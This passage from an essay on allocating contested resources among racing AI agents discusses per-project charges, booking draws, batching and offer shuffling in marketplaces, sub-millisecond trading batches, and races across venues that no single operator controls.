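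The owner can solve this by charging each project for the losses its jobs cause the others. The project would pay 50 for two machines, because it would displace jobs worth 40 and 10, and 10 for one machine. After paying, it would gain 90 from two machines and 80 from one, so it does best to bid for both. The owner can calculate these charges only if it knows which jobs belong to the same project.

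A booking site can only hold draws if people are willing to wait for the result. Patients booking a clinic appointment usually are, because they can't easily find another one. Restaurant customers have more choice, and if a restaurant takes an hour to reply, their agents may book a table at a rival that confirms at once. It makes more sense for the restaurant to hold draws only for the tables that cause races, such as Saturday evening tables when they first go on sale, and to confirm other bookings immediately.

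**In a marketplace**, the customer's agent makes the final choice, so a new marketplace rule may not be enough. Suppose three contractors offer to do the same job for £400, £450 and £500. If the marketplace collects the offers and shuffles them, no contractor gains by replying first. But an agent that accepts the first offer on the shuffled list pays £450 on average, while one that compares all three pays £400.

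Comparing offers also removes the benefit of duplicate entries. A contractor that holds three of five listings under different names would get 60% of the orders from agents that take the first offer on a shuffled list. The extra listings would not help it with agents that choose the lowest price, because all three contain the same offer.

The customer doesn't have to wait for the marketplace to act. The agent can collect offers itself for a minute before choosing, and its principal gets the benefit. Most of that benefit comes from the first few offers. If prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between £400 and £500, the lowest of n offers averages

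400 + 100/(n + 1)

That is £450 for one offer, £425 for three and about £409 for ten. Telling an agent to compare offers may not be enough, though. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* were told to find the lowest price and still usually took the first offer. A simple program that withholds every offer from the model until the deadline would be safer.

A marketplace might resist batching for the same reason exchanges do. If it sells businesses faster alerts about new customers, batching would make those alerts worth less.

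**A trading venue** needs the shortest batch interval. Budish and colleagues now think that batches of less than a millisecond may be enough, because the most common races last only 5 to 15 microseconds. These batches would barely delay investors, but they would not help slower AI agents. The venue already knows its members and can settle trades by price, so the main obstacle is the income it would lose.

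### Resources and agents outside an operator's control

Some contested resources have no single operator. If a share costs £10.00 on one exchange and £10.08 on another, agents may race to profit from the difference. Each exchange can batch its own orders, but neither controls trading on both. They could hold their auctions at the same moment, but only if they cooperated. Two research agents working on the same problem may also race to publish first. A journal could treat results that arrive within a few months of each other as simultaneous, but it could not make other journals do the same.

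Agents can also move to a venue that still rewards speed. In stock markets, however, Budish and colleagues predict that traders would choose a batch exchange for its better prices. In simulations by Wah and colleagues, fast programs did best by following slow ones, including into the batch market. But both results concern traders, who need others to trade with, while an agent looking for an appointment needs only a clinic with a free slot.

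Suppose one clinic assigns its slots by a draw at six o'clock while another nearby confirms bookings immediately. An agent can enter the draw, race for a slot at the second clinic in the meantime, and cancel that booking if it wins the draw. The first clinic has ended its own race but may have made the second clinic's race worse. A cancellation fee at the second clinic would discourage this. The two clinics could also hold a single draw for all their slots, as long as neither expects to attract more patients by confirming bookings immediately.
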